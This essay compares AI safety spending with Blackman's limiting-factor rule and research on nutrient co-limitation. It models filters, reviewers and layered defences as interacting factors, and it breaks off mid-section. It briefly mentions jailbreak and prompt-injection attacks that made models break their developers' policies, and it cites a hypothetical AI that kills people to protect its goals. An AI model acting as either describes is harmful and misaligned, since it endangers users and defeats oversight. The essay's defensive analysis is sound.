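# Blackman's single-limitation rule and AI safety spending: when strengthening one measure raises overall protection, and when it does nothing

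## Blackman's rule and the question it raises for a safety budget

Suppose a company that develops large AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, has another million dollars to spend on preventing harm. It is considering improving its output filter, a program that checks the model's replies and blocks the dangerous ones. The better filter may lower the risk. It may also do nothing if people who want dangerous material already get it by a route the filter doesn't cover, or if the filter already raises more alarms than the staff can handle.

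In *Optima and Limiting Factors* (1905), the plant physiologist F. F. Blackman proposed that a process depending on several factors runs at the pace of the slowest one, so adding more of any other factor changes nothing. He was writing about leaves, and applying his rule to AI safety spending is an analogy to be tested, not an established theory.

### The rule and its curve

At Cambridge, Blackman studied photosynthesis, in which plants use light to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water. Gabrielle Matthaei, Blackman's assistant until 1905, did much of the laboratory work behind the rule. Smith (1938) opens *Limiting Factors in Photosynthesis* by quoting the rule that when several separate factors govern the speed of a process, "the rate of the process is limited by the pace of the 'slowest' factor".

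The usual illustration is a leaf that gets enough light to use 5 milligrams of carbon dioxide an hour but receives only 1 milligram an hour. The leaf uses all of it, and its rate of use rises in step with the supply until both reach 5 milligrams an hour. Beyond that, extra carbon dioxide goes unused, and only brighter light will raise the rate. In symbols, if C is the carbon dioxide supplied per hour and L is the most the leaf can use per hour in the available light, the rate is min(C, L), the smaller of the two.

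The limiting factor is the one whose increase would speed up the process in its present state. This is carbon dioxide while C is below L, and light once C is above L. Under Blackman's single-limitation rule, only one factor limits the process at a time, and increasing any other has no effect.

Under Blackman's rule, a graph of the rate against the supply of gas rises in a straight line to a sharp corner and then stays level. Haxeltine and Prentice (1996) contrast this shape with a rectangular hyperbola, which approaches its ceiling gradually. The difference matters to anyone paying for the gas. On the hyperbola, each addition raises the rate a little less than the one before, so the buyer gets plenty of warning. The buyer gets no such warning on Blackman's curve, because every addition raises the rate by the same amount up to the corner and has no effect after it.

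The two shapes are hard to tell apart from data. *Microalgal kinetics*, a guide to algal growth, attributes the kink to two consecutive steps. The first speeds up as supply increases until it reaches the maximum speed of the second, and then the overall rate stops rising. According to the guide, a smooth curve fitted to such a system can look acceptable and still give the wrong constants. A good smooth fit is therefore weak evidence that no hard limit exists.

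Smith's measurements show how closely a real plant follows the rule. Smith kept fronds of a freshwater plant, *Cabomba caroliniana*, at 25.3°C and recorded how much oxygen they gave off at five light intensities and six concentrations of carbon dioxide. In the dimmest light, going from the lowest concentration to the highest raised the rate only from about 2.8 to 3.7 cubic millimetres of oxygen an hour for every 100 milligrams of plant. In the brightest light, the same increase in carbon dioxide raised it from 10.4 to 200. The pattern was the same for light. A nearly twentyfold increase in brightness raised the rate from about 9.7 to 10.4 when carbon dioxide was scarce, and from 62.5 to 200 when it was plentiful. Smith's curves bend gradually where Blackman's rule predicts a sharp corner, and later experiments contradict the rule more seriously. But well away from the corner, adding more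 of the abundant factor barely raised the rate.

### Rate and yield

People often confuse Blackman's rule with the law of the minimum, an older and very similar rule from farming. Under this law, the scarcest nutrient, relative to what the plant needs, sets the growth of the crop. Carl Sprengel proposed it as early as 1826 to guide the use of fertiliser, according to *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, and the chemist Justus von Liebig later made it popular. Saito, Goepfert and Ritt write in *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation* that Liebig's version was the 33rd of 50 principles of agricultural chemistry. It describes a field that starts with enough of every mineral but becomes barren for one kind of plant after repeated harvests remove a single constituent, such as soluble silica.

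Liebig's field has run out of a nutrient, whereas Blackman's leaf still receives carbon dioxide, but too slowly. According to Saito and colleagues, Liebig's law governs the total amount of living matter and Blackman's governs the speed of growth. The total depends on a stock and the speed depends on a flow, and the nutrient with the smallest stock need not be the one with the slowest flow.

Seawater, for example, holds about 2,000 micromoles of dissolved inorganic carbon per litre, but only about 1% of that is carbon dioxide. Most of the rest is bicarbonate, which turns into carbon dioxide slowly unless an enzyme helps. Carbon can therefore limit how fast algae grow even when the water contains far more carbon than they will ever use. Something else probably limits the final quantity of algae. Saito and colleagues calculated how much living matter each nutrient in a litre of surface water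 could support, and found that nitrogen, phosphorus and iron were all possible limits in the Sargasso Sea.

The same nutrient can also limit the growth rate at one time and the total number of cells at another. In some laboratory cultures, the liquid releases cobalt and zinc gradually. The pace of release limits the growth rate early on, and the shortage of metal limits the total later, when the cells have become numerous.

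A safety budget also has both a rate and a total to consider. A developer may employ enough reviewers to read a year's suspicious conversations and still fall far behind in the week it launches a new model. So anyone asking what limits protection has to say first whether they mean harm prevented per day or in total.

Scientists have applied the law of the minimum outside agriculture before, with mixed results. De Baar (1994), in *von Liebig's Law of the Minimum and plankton ecology (1899-1991)*, describes how Brandt in 1899 took the law on its own from Liebig's set of 50 interlinked laws and declared nitrogen the dominant limit on plankton in the sea. Nathansohn objected in 1908 that plankton numbers reflect a changing balance between growth and loss. The borrowed law led chemists to develop methods for measuring nutrients in the ocean, but de Baar concludes that a resemblance between plankton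 and crops does not justify applying it directly. Nathansohn's point also applies to AI to some extent. Safety measures weaken as attackers find ways around them, so a developer can spend steadily on one measure and only keep it as strong as it was.

### What a developer pays for

Here, a safety measure is anything a developer pays for to reduce harm, and a safety stack is all the measures protecting one AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers most of the common measures. It is the second edition of a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The table lists the main measures and adds the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

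| Measure | What it does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Removes dangerous material before the model learns from it | Expensive on very large datasets; errors also throw out useful text |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests and resist tricks | Staff to find new tricks; wrongly refused requests |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and replies | Extra computing power; wrongly blocked requests |
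| Monitoring of users | Finds and closes accounts that show signs of misuse | Staff time; may shut out honest safety researchers |
| Human approval | Puts a person between the AI system's decision and its effect | Delay; people tend to trust the system too much |
| Containment ("sandboxing") | Restricts what an AI system can reach, such as the internet or files | Some tasks become impossible |
| Security of model weights | Keeps thieves from copying the model and running it without safeguards | Security staff; slower work inside the company |

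Few of these costs show up as a single line in a budget. Wrongly refused requests are the least visible, because users bear most of the loss. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who asks about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. Someone studying public health and someone preparing an attack can word this question identically, so a developer that makes its filter stricter to stop the attacker will usually also refuse more people studying public health. The million dollars in the opening example would cover engineers and computers, but not the loss of users who leave.

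Developers fund several measures because each one sometimes fails. Bengio and colleagues report that one public initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, which made leading models break their own companies' policies. Refusal training can only prepare a model for kinds of failure that the developer has examples of, so attackers look for new kinds and developers patch them afterwards. The companies' own figures show that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, succeeded less often against models released up to August 2025 than against those from mid-2024. But when attackers were allowed ten attempts, they still succeeded at a rate that Bengio and colleagues call relatively high.

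Defence in depth means stacking independent and overlapping safeguards so that when one fails another still holds. A developer might combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests with a filter on requests, a filter on replies and a monitor for the whole exchange. The approach has been compared to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers were adopting this strategy by November 2025, with measures applied during training, at deployment and afterwards.

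This advice is hard to reconcile with Blackman's rule. If masks and vaccines both reduce infection, more of either helps, and there is no single slowest factor. If a safety stack instead works like a leaf in dim light, only one measure limits protection, and strengthening the others adds nothing. Much depends on whether the measures are independent, since a second filter that misses the same requests as the first is a poor backup. People are more confident in either picture than the evidence justifies. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

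### Marginal return and two predictions

Choosing between the two pictures requires knowing a measure's marginal return, which a developer could in principle determine. The marginal return is the fall in residual risk from the next unit of spending on that measure, where residual risk is the harm still expected after the whole stack has acted. If R is the residual risk and s is the amount already spent on the filter, for example, the marginal return is −∂R/∂s, the slope of the risk curve with its sign reversed so that a reduction counts as positive. Because the marginal return concerns only the next dollar, it may be zero even for a filter that has prevented thousands of harmful replies, just as a leaf may need light but be unable to use any more of it.

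An invented case shows how the rule would work. It closely resembles the leaf because both involve a flow through successive steps. A developer's filter flags 5,000 conversations a day for human reviewers, who have time to read only 1,000. One in ten flagged conversations is harmful, so the reviewers find 100 harmful users a day and close their accounts. The other 4,000 flagged conversations go unread.

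Now the developer spends its million on making the filter more sensitive, and it flags 6,000 conversations, of which one in ten is still harmful. The reviewers read 1,000 and close 100 accounts, as before. This illustrates the first prediction of Blackman's rule for a budget, which is that money spent on a measure that is not limiting is wasted. A manager who judges each measure separately will still see a success, because the filter is better and its scores on a test set will have gone up.

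Suppose instead that the million goes to reviewers and pays for another 1,000 readings a day. The number of accounts closed each day doubles to 200. A second, third and fourth million each add 100 more, until the staff can read all 5,000 flags and close 500 accounts. After a fifth million they could read 6,000 flags, but only 5,000 arrive. The filter is now the limiting factor, and the filter improvement that was worthless at the start would lead to another 100 closed accounts a day.

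The other prediction is this handover, in which fixing the limiting measure exposes the next one. In this pattern, called serial limitation, one factor limits first, and a second takes over once the first is in good supply. A developer that keeps hiring reviewers because the early hires helped will hire too many, with no sign of it in the figures beforehand.

Both predictions depend on what the money changes. The same million might have made the filter more accurate, so that one flag in five pointed to a harmful user instead of one in ten. The reviewers would then have found 200 harmful users in the same 1,000 readings. "Improving the filter" can therefore mean adding flags that reviewers have no time to read, or helping them find more harmful users in the time they have. Before calling a measure non-limiting, a developer has to know which of its properties would raise overall protection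 if improved.

Real returns may also diminish more gradually than in this example. *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws* describes how a microbe runs short of other internal resources as the supply of one nutrient grows, so each further increase adds less growth. With enough constraints, a series of straight segments, each flatter than the last, can match such a growth curve as closely as one likes. Safety spending could follow that pattern, in which case money spent on the less pressing measures would be inefficient but not entirely wasted.

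If the strict rule holds, a developer should spend its whole safety budget on the limiting measure until another measure becomes limiting, then move the money to that one. It should also be willing to pay a good deal to find out which measure is limiting. Most of an evenly spread budget would have no effect. If every measure has a positive marginal return, spreading the budget evenly loses much less, and may be prudent for a developer that does not know where its defences are weakest. Incidents at AI developers offer some evidence about which case applies, but the cleanest test would be to strengthen one measure at a time and see whether the residual risk falls. If an extra million spent on the filter and an extra million spent on reviewers would each lower that risk, Blackman's rule does not apply.

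## How ecologists tested the rule and found co-limitation

### Light and carbon dioxide

Plant scientists have run this kind of test for a century, using light, gas and fertiliser instead of filters and reviewers. Smith's measurements, which supported Blackman's rule where one factor was scarce, also provide one clear result.

Smith kept fronds in fairly bright light (21,900 metre-candles) at the second-highest of the six carbon dioxide concentrations, and they gave off oxygen at a rate of 119, in the same units as before. Raising only the light, to 123,000 metre-candles, brought the rate to 145. Raising only the carbon dioxide concentration, nearly fourfold, brought it to 150. Under Blackman's rule, at most one of those changes could have raised the rate. Raising both brought it to 200.

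The separate gains of 26 and 31 add up to 57, but the joint gain was 81. The joint addition was therefore super-additive, meaning that its effect exceeded the sum of the effects of each addition alone. This is also a case of co-limitation, in which two or more factors limit a process at once, because the rate responded to light and to carbon dioxide at the same time.

Smith measured every frond in the brightest light and the richest gas, set that reading to a standard value of 200 and scaled the frond's other readings to match, which removed differences between fronds. A second series about six months later gave 119, 146, 159 and 200. The separate gains added up to 67 this time, and the joint gain was again 81.

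Blackman's rule fits much better in the dimmest light. There the rate was about 4.1 at the second-highest concentration and 3.7 at the highest, so the extra gas did not raise it. This result is somewhat uncertain, because Smith thought the readings in that row were too imprecise to fix the position of a curve, and in the second series the rate more than doubled between the lowest concentration and the highest. Still, it is fairly clear that the rule generally works when one factor is much scarcer than the other and fails when the two are roughly in balance.

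Smith could derive curves of this shape from a cycle of two reactions. Light activates chlorophyll, and a second reaction uses the activated chlorophyll and carbon dioxide, returning the chlorophyll to its resting state. If either reaction speeds up, the chlorophyll spends less time in that half of the cycle and the whole cycle runs a little faster, so neither reaction has to be the single slow step.

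By then botanists had been arguing for years over the sharp corner in Blackman's curve. In *The Indirect Action of External Factors on Photosynthesis*, Van der Paauw describes Harder's 1921 report that even when one factor was scarce, more of the other still sped up photosynthesis. But according to an article in *Svensk botanisk tidskrift* (1921), the curve for shade plants levelled off in good agreement with Blackman's theory, while the curve for sun plants bent more gently.

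The best defence of the corner came from van den Honert (1930), who attributed the gentle bends to the structure of leaves in *Carbon dioxide assimilation and limiting factors*. Chloroplasts, the parts of a cell that carry out photosynthesis, receive different amounts of light and carbon dioxide depending on where they are in the leaf. If those near the surface have plenty of light but too little carbon dioxide, and those deeper down have enough carbon dioxide but too little light, then extra carbon dioxide will help the first group and extra light will help the second. The leaf as a whole will respond to both, even though each chloroplast follows Blackman's rule.

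To get round this, van den Honert used a film of the alga *Hormidium* only one cell thick. The results came very close to the ideal Blackman curve. When carbon dioxide was scarce, the rate of photosynthesis was limited by how fast the gas diffused to the cells.

Van der Paauw studied the same alga with better lighting, expecting that this might sharpen the light curve as well, but the curve stayed smooth. The sharp corner in the carbon dioxide curve also disappeared when van der Paauw slowed photosynthesis with narcotics. Singh and Lal did not obtain ideal Blackman curves in 1935 either.

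Van der Paauw conceded that one reliable sharp curve is stronger evidence for Blackman's rule than ten smooth ones are against it, because careless technique can round off a real corner but is unlikely to create one. So van den Honert's corner was probably real, but it vanished when van der Paauw slowed a later step in the chain. It had appeared in a film one cell thick with a single slow step at the start, which is simpler than most leaves and probably most organisations.

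### The factorial experiment

Ecologists usually test for co-limitation with a factorial experiment. They divide a field, or a batch of lake water, into four parts. They add nothing to the first, nutrient A to the second, nutrient B to the third and both to the fourth, then compare growth. The fourth part is essential because an experiment that adds only one nutrient at a time cannot detect an effect that depends on having both.

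*Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?* (Held and Manhart, 2024) describes four main outcomes. The yields in this table are invented to illustrate each one.

| Outcome | Nothing added | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Serial limitation | 10 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Additive co-limitation | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Super-additive co-limitation | 10 | 13 | 15 | 25 |

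Smith's readings of 119, 145, 150 and 200 belong in the bottom row.

A super-additive result does not by itself prove co-limitation. In the serial row, A alone adds nothing, B alone adds 5, and the two together add 12. The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains even though only one nutrient limits growth at any moment. B limits growth at first, and A limits it once the plot has enough B. Fahey, Fisk and colleagues point out in *Co-limitation in northern hardwood forest ecosystems* that a generous dose of both nutrients can relieve one shortage after the other before anyone measures the crop.

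An experiment on barley shows such a handover in a real crop. In *Two-way NxP fertilisation experiment on barley (Hordeum vulgare)*, extra nitrogen did nothing for plants that received 0.25 millimoles of phosphorus or less. Above that level, extra nitrogen raised the yield strongly and extra phosphorus did little or nothing. The researchers call the interaction synergistic, which is ecologists' usual word for super-additive, and it is super-additive as the table defines the term. But a grower could have done well by following Blackman's advice exactly, buying phosphorus up to the critical level and then nitrogen.

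For this reason, *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities* (Harpole, Ngai and colleagues, 2011) excludes serial limitation from its strict definition of co-limitation. The definition covers independent co-limitation, in which the plants respond to each nutrient alone, and simultaneous co-limitation, in which they respond only when they get both.

Only independent co-limitation clearly contradicts Blackman's rule. Suppose a leaf is exactly at the corner of his curve, receiving 5 milligrams of carbon dioxide an hour and just enough light to use it. Adding only carbon dioxide or only light does nothing, but adding both raises the rate of photosynthesis. A plot of such plants would look simultaneously co-limited. Harpole and colleagues accept that this could be treated as a special case of the law of the minimum, in which two equally scarce nutrients act as one. That interpretation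 doesn't work for independent co-limitation, because each nutrient has an effect without the other.

### What the experiments found

Harpole and colleagues collected 641 factorial experiments with nitrogen and phosphorus on land, in fresh water and in the sea. In 54% of them, the two nutrients together produced some kind of super-additive response.

| Response of plant or algal mass | Experiments | Share |
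|---|---|---|
| Only to both nutrients together (simultaneous co-limitation) | 114 | 18% |
| To each nutrient alone (independent co-limitation) | 65 | 10% |
| To one nutrient alone, and super-additively to both (serial limitation) | 141 | 22% |
| To one nutrient only (single limitation) | 95 | 15% |
| Some kind of negative response | 95 | 15% |
| No response | 131 | 20% |

The first two rows add up to the 28% of experiments that met the strict definition of co-limitation. Single and serial limitation together account for 37%, so the old law still describes more of these experiments than strict co-limitation does. Harpole and colleagues nevertheless reject the law for at least one experiment in four. A defender of the law could count the 114 simultaneous cases as ties between two equally scarce nutrients. Only the 65 independent cases, about one in ten experiments, would then be clear exceptions.

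That defence requires a remarkable number of ties. Many of them more likely result from how Harpole and colleagues counted responses. They recorded a response only if growth rose at least 38.5% above the untreated plots, a threshold they chose because it best matched the results of ordinary significance tests in a subset of 124 experiments. A nutrient that raised growth by 20% on its own was therefore counted as having no effect. With lower thresholds, many more experiments showed independent co-limitation. The share meeting the strict definition ranged from about 40% to 25% as the threshold rose from 5% to more than 200%.

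A developer testing safety measures would face the same problem. If its tests can detect only large reductions in harm, it will tend to conclude that one measure matters and the rest do not, whether or not this is true. But lowering the threshold also lets in more chance results, so the 40% figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

In 73 experiments, at least one treatment left the plants smaller than if they had received nothing. Poisoning is an unlikely explanation for most of these, since in 59 of them the loss caused by a single nutrient disappeared when the researchers added both. Harpole and colleagues suggest that adding only one nutrient unbalanced the plants' internal chemistry. Blackman's rule doesn't account for such losses, because on his curve, adding more of an abundant factor has no effect at worst.

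Ecologists have also tried to predict what limits a site from the nutrients already there, without fertilising it, but with little success. Harpole and colleagues could not predict the type of limitation from the ratio of total nitrogen to total phosphorus, possibly because the totals include nutrients that plants cannot use. The ratio of the two elements in leaves has not worked much better. According to Fahey and colleagues, it failed to predict how either grassland or hardwood trees would respond to fertiliser.

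Held and Manhart gathered 71 published tests on microbes from the sea, lakes, brackish water and soil, and researchers claimed to find co-limitation in 55% of them. Held and Manhart compare this with the 28% that Harpole and colleagues found by applying a single strict definition to every study's data, and suggest that researchers are seeing co-limitation more often as evidence accumulates. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 55% counts what each group of researchers claimed. Under a broader definition, Harpole and colleagues found 54%.

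Held and Manhart's more basic criticism of the evidence is that distinguishing true co-limitation from serial limitation requires testing many combinations of resource amounts. Even the 71 tests in their own survey were all factorial experiments, which typically add one dose of each resource to one starting condition. The same organism can appear to be limited by one resource under one starting condition and by two under another.

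Sperfeld, Martin-Creuzburg and Wacker, in *Multiple resource limitation theory applied to herbivorous consumers*, carried out such a scan with the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They started with a food that lacked both cholesterol and eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid the fleas need. They then combined eight levels of cholesterol with eight levels of the fatty acid to make 64 diets, and weighed the fleas after five and a half days. Fleas without cholesterol hardly grew, however much of the fatty acid they ate, as Blackman's rule would predict. But where both nutrients were in moderately short supply, a model based on the minimum rule consistently overestimated growth. A curve in which both nutrients limit growth at once fitted the results for these diets better.

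This resembles what Smith found with light and gas. It also suggests that someone who relies on the rule will be about right when one shortage is much larger than the others, but will expect too much when several moderate shortages combine.

In long experiments, the limiting nutrient can also change. Wilcots, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviation of nutrient co-limitation increases grassland biomass production, but not carbon storage*, report on 13 years of adding nutrients to grassland. Nitrogen alone increased plant mass, and nitrogen combined with other nutrients increased it more. The researchers call this serial co-limitation, though under the strict definition it is serial limitation, not co-limitation.

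What limited the grassland also depended on which outcome the researchers measured. The mix of plant types, such as grasses and broad-leaved plants, changed only when the plots received all the nutrients together. Nitrogen had no direct effect on soil carbon, whether the researchers added it alone or with other nutrients. The limiting measure in a safety stack will likewise depend on the threat if, say, one measure limits protection against fraud and another limits protection against theft of the model.

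The evidence for true co-limitation is stronger in New Hampshire's forests. Fahey and colleagues describe a factorial experiment that began in 2011 in 13 forest stands. After eight years, adding nitrogen or phosphorus alone had increased aboveground growth, and adding both had increased it more. The amount of falling leaves and other fine litter did not respond significantly.

Co-limitation is also common among the drifting algae of the surface ocean, according to *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation*, which compares experiments from many regions. Phosphorus was not the primary limit in any of the experiments, and adding it alone barely changed growth on average. But in waters where phosphorus was scarce relative to nitrogen, adding both usually produced faster growth than adding nitrogen alone. Phosphorus was mostly a serial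 limit in those waters, restricting growth once nitrogen had been added, and only occasionally limited growth alongside nitrogen.

### Why several factors can limit at once

Van den Honert's argument about chloroplasts also applies to a meadow. If one species is short of nitrogen and its neighbour is short of phosphorus, either fertiliser will increase the total yield, even though each species has only one limit. Harpole and colleagues cite a stronger theoretical claim by Danger and colleagues. When species compete, changes in nutrient supply change the mix of species, and this necessarily makes the whole community co-limited, even if every species obeys the law of the minimum.

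In a fertiliser experiment described in *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs*, yearly growth above ground rose 15% with nitrogen, 6% with phosphorus and 33% with both. Most of the gain came from forbs, the broad-leaved plants without woody stems, which increased by only about 10% with either nutrient alone but by 76% with both. A mixture of species limited by different nutrients would not explain this response, since it came mainly from plants that needed the two nutrients together. Such mixtures explain additive effects more easily than super-additive ones, in which the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains.

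Co-limitation can also arise because one resource helps an organism get another. For example, the enzyme that lets algae turn bicarbonate quickly into carbon dioxide normally contains zinc, so an alga short of zinc is also short of usable carbon. Saito and colleagues distinguish this type of co-limitation from the type in which two nutrients do unrelated jobs. In another type, one metal can replace another, as cobalt can replace zinc in some algae, so more of either relieves the same shortage.

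*N-P Co-Limitation of Primary Production and Response of Arthropods* reports that nitrogen directly limits plant growth on the bare pumice left by the eruption of Mount St. Helens. Adding phosphorus also increased plant cover. It first helped lupins, which host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air, and the lupins then helped other plants spread. Phosphorus took one or two years longer than nitrogen to affect plant cover, but its effect was eventually as large. An experiment that ended after the first season would have missed this effect and supported Blackman's rule.

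Sometimes a single investment brings in two resources directly. Farrior et al. (2013) mention leaves, which capture light and take in carbon dioxide. A plant that grows more leaves relieves both shortages, so it makes little sense to assign the effort to just one. Many of a safety team's purchases work the same way. An engineer who builds better logs of what a model does helps both the people who monitor users and those who train the next filter.

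Plants also shift their effort towards whatever they lack. A tree short of phosphorus can put more into the roots and enzymes that obtain it. Fahey and colleagues describe a theory that, under steady conditions, plants should adjust until all their resources are about equally limiting. A computer model based on the theory predicted that the New Hampshire trees would mostly lack nitrogen in the first 15 years or so after logging and phosphorus at around 40 years, and that nitrogen and phosphorus would limit growth together after about a century.

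This could explain why so many sites look balanced. A developer that follows Blackman's advice and keeps moving money to its limiting measure will end up like the old forest, with several measures limiting protection at about the same level. If the strict rule holds, strengthening any one measure will then do nothing, and the developer will have to strengthen several together. A manager who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them worked.

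Rounded corners may also have a chemical cause, which would apply even to a single cell. In *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, Jinyun Tang and William Riley start from the law of mass action, the standard account of how a reaction's speed depends on the concentrations of its reactants. They treat growth as the work of one central enzyme that must bind two ingredients before it can make anything. They derive three approximations from this model, and the law of the minimum is the crudest of them.

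The approximations differ in how they count waiting time. Suppose the enzyme needs one second to assemble its product, and each ingredient takes one second on average to arrive. The law of the minimum counts only the longer average wait. Here the two are equal, so it gives one product every 2 seconds. Adding the two waits gives one every 3 seconds. In the most accurate approximation, the enzyme waits for both ingredients at once but often has one while still waiting for the other, which gives one product every 2.5 seconds.

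Doubling the supply of one ingredient cuts its average wait to half a second. The law of the minimum still gives 2 seconds, because the other wait has not changed. The more accurate approximation gives about 2.2 seconds, down from 2.5. Chance delays in the arrival of either ingredient can hold up the work, so increasing the supply of either one helps.

Tang and Riley then fitted all three approximations to eight sets of data. On two sets from algae given phosphorus and vitamin B12, the three fitted about equally well. On six sets from wetland plants given nitrogen and phosphorus, the law of the minimum fitted poorly, especially on the second harvest of cattails. The algae results only weakly support the law, because most of those measurements came from conditions where one nutrient was far scarcer than the other or both were very low, and the three approximations give nearly the same predictions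 there. Held and Manhart say that existing data on growth rates generally refute the law of the minimum but are too uncertain to show which alternative model of co-limitation is right.

### Lakes, where the aim is to stop growth

The most practical defence of single limitation comes from people trying to reduce the growth of algae and cyanobacteria in lakes. Sewage and farm runoff carry nitrogen and phosphorus into the water, where the two nutrients feed thick blooms. Managers have disagreed for years over whether to cut phosphorus alone or nitrogen as well.

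People who favor cutting both nitrogen and phosphorus can cite co-limitation as a reason. *Controlling Cyanobacterial Blooms in Hypertrophic Lake Taihu, China* reports that adding either nutrient alone to water from the lake did little to stimulate the four main groups of algae and cyanobacteria, while adding both stimulated all four. Harpole and colleagues mention a 2009 proposal by Conley and colleagues to remove both nutrients from wastewater, and the reply that cutting nitrogen may achieve little because some cyanobacteria can take nitrogen from the air.

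Chorus and Spijkerman (2020), in *What Colin Reynolds could tell us about nutrient limitation, N:P ratios*, defend both phosphorus control and the law of the minimum. They follow the late lake ecologist Colin Reynolds, who held that light typically limits algae in winter and phosphorus becomes the limit in spring. They think cutting phosphorus is sufficient if managers get its concentration low enough.

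They think researchers often infer co-limitation from the wrong lakes. Phosphorus does not limit algae in water with more than about 3 to 10 micrograms of dissolved phosphorus per litre, and nitrogen does not limit them above about 100 to 130 micrograms of dissolved nitrogen per litre. In very nutrient-rich lakes, the algae grow so densely that they shade one another, and light becomes the limit. The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in such water is a poor guide to what limits the algae, just as the ratio of flour to eggs does not matter to a baker who has a month's supply of both.

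But their case holds even if co-limitation is real. Suppose a lake has enough phosphorus for 10 tonnes of algae and enough nitrogen for 10 tonnes. In a factorial experiment, growth would increase only when researchers added both nutrients, but a manager could reduce the algae by cutting phosphorus alone. With enough phosphorus for only 3 tonnes, the lake can support at most 3 tonnes, however much nitrogen it has. Cutting nitrogen to the same level as well would not lower the total any further.

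Increasing growth requires supplying everything that is missing, but making just one needed resource scarce is enough to stop it. Held and Manhart apply the same reasoning to disease. When two resources limit a microbe at once, a doctor must provide both to help a beneficial microbe grow, but can hold back a harmful one by taking away either.

The argument depends largely on phosphorus falling "low enough". If it is only partly cut, co-limitation matters again, because algae that respond to both nutrients will decline further if both are reduced. Chorus and Spijkerman accept that cutting nitrogen as well may help in some places, such as shallow lakes that already hold a lot of phosphorus and where bacteria remove nitrogen quickly. They want managers to assess each lake separately. The two camps disagree mainly about whether a manager can make one nutrient scarce enough to limit algae on its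 own, and less about whether co-limitation exists.

The lake is a better model than the wheat field for some safety decisions. A developer can think of protection as a crop, with filters, reviewers and security as its nutrients, but it can also think of harm as the crop and try to starve it, as lake managers do with algae. Someone who wants to use a model for fraud needs an account, a model that will comply and a reply that gets past the filter. If the developer could reliably deny any one of these, it would not need to improve the others. But most safety measures reduce what an attacker can get without bringing it near zero. An attacker may also have another supply, just as cyanobacteria can take nitrogen from the air when a manager removes it from the water.

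## Ways of combining measures, and what each implies for the next dollar

When an attacker can get the same help in two ways, the value of improving the defences on either one depends on how the measures combine. Suppose a fraudster can reach a company's model by two routes, meaning separate paths to the same harm. Route A is the public chatbot, which has three layers, or measures that stand in sequence on one path: refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on replies. Each layer has a miss rate of 10%, so it lets through one harmful request in ten. Route B is a service for business customers with a single monitor, which has a miss rate of 5%.

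If the layers on Route A fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. With one attempt on each route, the fraudster can expect 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051 successes.

### The minimum

Blackman's rule, which was min(C, L) for the leaf, has the simplest formula. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the protection that each measure gives, the protection of the whole stack is

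P = min(p₁, p₂, …).

Raising the smallest p by one point raises P by one point, so the marginal return on the weakest measure is the number of points a dollar adds to its p. The marginal return on every other measure is zero, even if improving it is cheap.

The formula gives overall protection of 95%, the lower of Route A's 99.9% and Route B's 95%. Halving one miss rate on Route A raises that route's protection to 99.95% but leaves overall protection at 95%. Halving the miss rate on Route B raises overall protection to 97.5%.

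The formula is exact for the filter and reviewers in the earlier example, where the number of accounts closed each day is a tenth of the flags or of the readings, whichever is smaller. It is wrong for the three layers on Route A, where the weakest layer stops 90% of harmful requests but all three together stop 99.9%.

### The product

Layers that fail independently follow a product. If T is the threat, meaning the expected number of harmful attempts, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the miss rates, the residual risk is

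R = T × m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

Cutting any one of the miss rates m₁, m₂ and m₃ by a tenth cuts their product, R, by a tenth. The next dollar spent on a layer therefore lowers R by the same fraction as it lowers that layer's miss rate. Since R is the same for every layer, money should go wherever cutting the miss rate by a tenth costs least.

This advice often contradicts Blackman's. Suppose one layer misses 80% of harmful requests and another misses 10%. Lowering the weak layer's miss rate by five percentage points cuts the risk by a sixteenth, while lowering the strong layer's by the same amount cuts it in half. Weakness alone doesn't justify spending on a layer, though a weak layer may still be the better buy if improving it is cheap.

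Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply the product to far larger dangers, such as engineered pandemics, asteroids and an AI system that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They divide humanity's defences into prevention, response and resilience. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery.

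Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three factors people can halve the most times with the money available, because halving any one of them halves p. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will very probably be a global one, and there may be little anyone can do about it at that stage. They would therefore leave g alone and spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food production. Under the minimum formula, only spending on the nearly useless response layer would be worthwhile.

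The multiplication is always correct because g and e are conditional probabilities, each applying only to cases that got past the previous layer. But halving c halves p only if g and e stay the same when c falls. They may change if the cases that better prevention stops are the ones that response would have stopped anyway. The same problem affects filters whose misses coincide.

The product also gives an unusual result in a factorial experiment. Halving one miss rate on Route A removes 0.0005 expected successes. Halving two removes 0.00075, because the second improvement acts on only half the original risk. The joint gain is therefore sub-additive, meaning smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Held and Manhart mention this outcome as possible for nutrients but say that most of the common growth models do not produce it. A developer that tests two layers and finds a disappointing combined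 benefit has not shown that either layer is redundant, since independent layers give the same result.

### The sum over routes

Separate routes add up:

R = R_A + R_B.

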